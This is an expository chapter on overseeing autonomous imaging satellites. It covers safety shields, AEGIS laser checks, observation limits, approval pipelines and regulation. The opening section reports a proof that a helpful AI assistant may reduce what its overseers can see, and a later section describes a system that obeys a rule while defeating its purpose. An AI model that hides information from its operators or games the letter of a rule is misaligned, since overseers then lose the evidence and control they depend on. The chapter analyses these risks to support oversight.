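Even an auditor with full access may depend on the system for evidence. If a satellite chose every picture in the archive, the auditor is judging its choices by what those choices revealed. This can be a problem even without bad intentions.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant want the same outcome but see different parts of the situation. It proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes reduce what the person can observe, even when an otherwise equivalent action would not.

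An assistant may interfere with what a person observes to pass on information that only the assistant has. It may also hide something to learn what the person prefers, by seeing what they choose without it. This incentive disappears if the person can state their preferences directly. The assistant may also have reason to hide information from someone who tends to make mistakes, if seeing it would make a bad decision more likely.

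Suppose operators send a crew whenever a blurry picture might show smoke, and most of these trips are wasted. A system that learned to avoid wasted trips might stop photographing hazy hillsides. The operators would see clearer pictures and fewer false alarms, and the system's choices might even be right on average, but if one of those hillsides were burning, the operators would have no picture of it.

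The proof shows that operators can't assume a system will reveal as much as possible just because it shares their goals, but it concerns idealised games and is not evidence that working satellites hide anything. The control sample is a partial remedy only if a separate program draws the targets and the pictures reach the auditor without passing through the system's own filters. If the satellite's scheduler picked the 149 random places itself, the auditor would again be relying on views the system had selected.

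## Limits on where the system may point

An audit finds a bad choice after the system has made it. If operators know that an instrument must never point at the Sun, or that a harbour is off limits, they can rule out that target beforehand. Some limits physically stop the sensor, while others, such as laws and licences, only make someone answerable for where it pointed.

### Two checks on a Mars laser

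Sunlight can damage SuperCam, the laser instrument on the Perseverance rover, if it points too close to the Sun. Its laser, which leaves small pits even in a titanium calibration target, could also hit the rover.

AEGIS checks for both dangers before it chooses a rock. According to NASA JPL, it uses the Sun's current position and zones that operators have defined. It also checks the laser's path against a model of the rover that includes the actual positions of the arm and suspension.

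The rover's flight software then checks every command again, whether a person or AEGIS chose the target. According to Francis and colleagues, the software blocks commands to point SuperCam near the Sun unless the instrument's focus is in a safe position, and commands to move the focus while the instrument points there. It also blocks the laser from firing if the beam would cross the rover or a safety margin around it.

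The flight software could protect the rover without AEGIS's checks, but each time it blocked AEGIS, the rover would lose some or all of an observation. AEGIS checks first so that it can pick another rock. By September 2024, no AEGIS operation on Perseverance had triggered the flight software's protections, and NASA JPL's page still reported none in 2026.

This is a good record for AEGIS's own checks. The flight software has not had to catch a mistake by AEGIS, so the record doesn't show how well it would do so. The two layers could also fail together if they relied on the same wrong information, such as a bad estimate of the rover's tilt.

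A safe target can become unsafe after AEGIS picks it. If the arm moves between SuperCam and the rock, the laser could hit the arm. If the rover drives, the rock will be in a different direction, perhaps close to the Sun or behind part of the rover. The software therefore checks again just before the measurement and rejects the target if the arm or wheels have moved. This seems to rule out targets even after harmless movements, so planners avoid scheduling any movement between the choice and the measurement.

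### From a sentence to a shield

AEGIS can calculate which directions are dangerous. It is harder to tell which actions are dangerous for a satellite with a learned policy, because a picture that is safe to take now may leave too little power for later. A shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces any action that breaks a stated rule. For each state s, it has a set of allowed actions, A(s):

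- If the policy's action is in A(s), the satellite carries it out.
- If not, the satellite does something from A(s) instead.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield so that it may not change an action that is already allowed.

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, built shields from an ordinary sentence: never let the battery fall below 20%, and never let the reaction wheels exceed 80% of their maximum speed. Reaction wheels are spinning wheels that turn the satellite. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, the rule is

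G ¬(low battery ∨ fast wheels)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The satellite's task uses F, which means "at some moment", as in F(good picture).

The software turns the rule into a shield in four steps:

1. It converts the formula into a simple program that detects when a sequence of events has broken the rule.
2. It divides battery charge, wheel speed and the satellite's rotation rate into bands, which gives 100 simplified states.
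3. It simulates each action 10,000 times from each state and counts where the satellite ends up.
4. It allows an action only if the estimated chance of breaking the rule is below a limit, in this case 5%.

Suppose the battery is in the band just above 20%, and taking a picture drains it below 20% in 800 of the 10,000 simulations. The risk is 8%, so the shield blocks the picture and the satellite might charge instead. If this happened in only 400 simulations, a 4% risk, the shield would allow the picture.

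The simplest version checks only one step ahead, so it can let the satellite reach a state from which every action is too risky. A two-step version also avoids those states, and a third calculates the risk over a longer period. Traditional methods require the risk to be zero, and in this test they allowed no actions.

### What shields cost

Researchers had already tested shields on simulated imaging satellites. In *Autonomous Image Tasking for Surface Mapping of Large Bodies*, Nazmy and Schaub (2021) trained a satellite to photograph Boulder, Colorado, with one sensor at least every 6 minutes and another at least every 30. Nazmy, Harris, Lahijanian and Schaub (2022) extended this work. Their shield also kept the satellite safe in a simulated orbit around the Moon, although they had trained the policy on a location on Earth. But the risks that shield accounted for came from experts' intuition,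 and Reed and colleagues point out that this limits what the shield can guarantee.

Reed's team gave their satellite three orbits to take five good pictures while alternating between two imaging modes. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs of each combination with the two-step shield.

| What the policy trained on | Shield in use | Completed the task | Broke the safety rule | Satellite failed |
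|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Task only | Yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Task and safety rule | No | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Task and safety rule | Yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Task and safety rule, with the shield on | Yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the success rate is about 11 percentage points lower with the shield, but it counts runs in which the satellite broke the safety rule. Without the shield, the satellite broke the rule in 55.3% of runs, so at most 44.7% can have completed the task safely. With the shield, at least 81.4% did.

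The shield worked best with a policy that had learned the safety rule without the shield. In successful runs, it replaced about 4 of that policy's 90 actions, compared with 13 for the policy trained only on the task. A policy trained with the shield on learned to rely on it, and the shield replaced more than half of its actions. That training included no penalty for replaced actions. *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking* (Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, August 2026) reported that adding such a penalty led to higher rewards and fewer interventions.

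Shields matter more on longer missions. In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub trained a policy on three-orbit simulations and then ran it for 90 orbits, or about six days. Only 49.8% of the satellites survived without a shield, compared with more than 99% with any of four shields. The shielded satellites earned less reward per orbit but more in total because they lasted longer. They earned about as much as the unshielded satellites that survived.

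One of the four shields was a set of handwritten rules, such as making the satellite charge if its battery might not last through the next period in the Earth's shadow. It changed about 1.5% of the policy's actions, while the automatically built shields changed about 6%. Judging from the failure percentages, it failed twice in 600 runs, against one or no failures for the others, so the difference could be chance. Operators may prefer the handwritten rules because they are readable, even though they have no mathematical guarantee.

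The guarantee for the other shields applies only to the simplified model, and Reed's team calculated the model's probabilities from a simulator. If the real battery drained faster than in the simulator, the true risk could exceed 5%.

These shields protected only the satellite, but operators could write a similar rule to keep a place out of its pictures, such as G ¬(harbour in picture). The rule would need to cover everything in the frame, because just removing the harbour from the target list would still let the satellite photograph it in the background of a picture of the farm.

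A shield also makes the satellite's behavior harder to explain. If the satellite charges its battery instead of photographing the fire, the shield may have overridden the policy, and studying the policy won't reveal that. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes an interface that shows operators both the action the autonomous system proposed and the action the satellite took after the safety check.

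### Time limits and the right to refuse

Some rules limit how often a system may interrupt its planned work. The Rubin Observatory can interrupt its survey plan for events such as gravitational waves, high-energy neutrinos or potentially hazardous asteroids. *Rubin ToO 2024* says that the survey's strategy committee recommended spending up to 3% of observing time on these interruptions. If observations take similar amounts of time, that is about 60,000 of the two million planned, or 60 full nights over ten years.

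People also supervise the interruptions. Rubin Observatory's *Target of Opportunity (ToO)* describes a board that advises on what should trigger them and an observer who guides them in real time. Much of the process is automatic, so one aim of a four-week trial in autumn 2025 was to find out how experts could interact with it effectively (MacBride, *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity Mock Data Challenge*).

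A cap protects the survey as a whole but not any particular observation. A few false alarms could use up much of the allowance, and one interruption could spoil a measurement that astronomers can't repeat. At the Lowell Discovery Telescope in Arizona, a team that wants to interrupt must phone the control room, and observers whose work is officially time-critical may refuse, according to Lowell Observatory's *Overview of Target of Opportunity Programs*.

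When a satellite must look, decide and turn within 90 seconds, its operators do not have time to approve each picture by phone. They have to give their approval before the pass, for example by allowing the satellite to photograph any suspected fire but no harbour. They then depend on the software to classify each target correctly. If it mistakes a burning ship in a harbour for a wildfire, the approval for fires could let it take a picture the operators meant to forbid.

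### Propose, check, authorise

Language models need a similar arrangement because they can propose actions that nobody anticipated. *Satellite Intelligence* recommends testing each proposal with conventional software. If the satellite can't carry out the proposal, the software returns the errors and the model tries again. Once a plan passes, flight software or a person on the ground authorises it, depending on a safety category that people set in advance.

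People should decide in advance which categories of the model's proposals need human approval. If the model decided this itself, it could wrongly treat a harbour as routine, and nobody would see the request.

*Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation* (Tsai and Chung, 2026) presents a tool that people and AI agents can use to check a mission plan against ten rules before the plan goes to the satellite. One rule rejects a plan that needs a special processor but names no alternative in case that processor is unavailable. The rules are separate from the rest of the software, so an outside auditor can run them on any plan.

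The tool could not enforce a ban on pictures of one harbour without changes. Its plans describe a region only as land or ocean, so a rule would have to ban all pictures of the ocean or none. The tool also doesn't verify who submitted a plan or defend against someone who writes a harmful one on purpose.

Even a thorough check can approve the wrong plan. Suppose an operator asks for a picture of Newport in Wales and the model enters the coordinates of Newport in Rhode Island. If the satellite has enough power, time and storage for that picture, the plan passes.

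*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes this kind of error in OrbitTAMP, a system that turns written instructions into spacecraft movements. In a test with 100 commands, letting a model revise its work twice after automatic checks raised the share of exact translations from 75% to 88%. Allowing five revisions did not improve this further, and some plans with the correct format but the wrong meaning could still pass the checks.

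*From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that manages satellite communications rather than cameras. Besides checking physical limits, the system compares the model's output with the user's original request to try to catch misunderstandings. If a check fails, it alerts a person and shows them the model's reasoning and the results of a simulation. For the Newport request, the simplest safeguard would be to show the operator the location on a map before they approve it.

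### Masked zones and level cameras

Security cameras often use privacy masks, which are solid blocks that cover part of the picture, such as a neighbour's window. The owner or installer usually sets them. On a camera that turns and zooms, the software has to move and resize the mask to keep it over the window. If someone knocks the camera out of position, the mask may cover a wall and leave the window visible.

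A mask limits what people see, but not necessarily where the camera points. If the tracking software receives the picture before the mask is applied, the camera can follow someone behind the mask. If the mask is applied only when someone watches the video, the stored recording may still show the masked area. An owner who wants to prevent both needs to limit the camera's movement or mask the picture before any other software uses it.

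Some US police departments restrict where a drone's camera may point on the way to or from an emergency. A common rule is to keep the camera level with the horizon, so that it doesn't look down into gardens along the route. These rules are usually departmental policies, so they differ from place to place, and a pilot can break them unless the drone's software enforces them.

A level camera still records some of the ground. If the drone flies at 60 metres and its camera sees 20 degrees above and below the horizon, the nearest ground in the picture is about 165 metres away (60 / tan 20°). Gardens beyond that are visible, though at a shallow angle and in less detail. The department could tilt the camera up by 20 degrees to remove level ground from view, and log the camera's angle throughout the flight so an auditor can check it.

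### Licences and the EU AI Act

US companies need a federal licence to operate an imaging satellite. Under rules issued in 2020, the licence conditions depend partly on whether similar pictures are available from other sources. For satellites that can do things foreign ones can't, the government may order temporary limits on what they photograph or release. The licences cover private satellites, not Mars rovers, ground telescopes or government satellites such as GOSAT-2.

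Some restrictions allow a satellite to point at a place but limit the detail in its pictures. A 1996 US law limits the detail in licensed satellites' pictures of Israel, based on what is already available commercially, so a company may have to reduce the detail in its pictures. In 2020 the US government changed the limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres.

Temporary orders are harder to apply to a satellite that chooses its own targets. If an order arrives between ground contacts, the satellite will keep using its old list of restricted areas until the company can send the new one. A satellite barred from photographing a harbour might also cue one licensed in another country to do it. The companies would have to send the restriction with the cue and agree on whether the second satellite must follow it.

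The EU AI Act regulates systems mainly by how people use them. Apart from bans, its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, including some police work, border control and deciding where to send emergency services first. A satellite that photographs crops would probably not be covered, but one whose fire alerts determine where crews go might be. The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and those built solely for scientific research.

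High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. The Act also requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. It doesn't explicitly require a list of the targets that a scheduler rejected, so a log could meet the legal requirements and still be too limited for the audits described earlier.

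The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until as late as December 2027, so operators need to check the amended text before relying on either date. A separate ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has applied, with some exceptions, since February 2025. It doesn't cover cameras that turn to follow someone without identifying them.

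### Choosing among permitted targets

None of these limits determines which permitted target a system will choose. Suppose the operators forbid the satellite to photograph the harbour. This rules out three of the six possible pairs of sites and leaves three:

| System | Pair it chooses |
|---|---|
| Original weighted score | Farm and fire |
| Expected information gain | Forest and fire |
| Policy that learned to avoid long turns | Possibly farm and forest |

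All three systems comply with the rule, but one of them might not observe a suspected fire. The rule applies equally to all three, so an operator would have to examine that system's reward to find out why.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same division mathematically. Its shield limits the available actions, and an ordinary learning method then finds the policy that earns the most reward within those limits. A satellite trained this way will operate safely, but it will still choose easy pictures if they earn more reward.

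Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 90-orbit test shows that the underlying policy still affects performance when a shield is used. They trained one policy in a simulation where the satellite could not run out of power, so it never learned to charge. Satellites using this policy lasted 2.4 orbits on average without a shield, but at least 99.5% survived with one. When there were many targets, the shielded policy earned less reward than policies that had learned to manage power, probably because the shield sometimes made the satellite charge while passing over an area crowded with targets. The other policies could charge at better times.

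A system can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. If the satellite may not aim within 1 kilometre of the harbour, it could aim 1.1 kilometres away and still photograph the ships. The operators could widen the zone, but they might then lose pictures of the farm. They would do better to define what must not appear in the picture and test the rule against the camera's field of view.

If the operators want the satellite to photograph something, they have to add a requirement. They might tell it to observe every suspected fire at least once a day and the forest at least once a month. If the scheduler finds that no plan meets every requirement, the operators must decide which one to relax.
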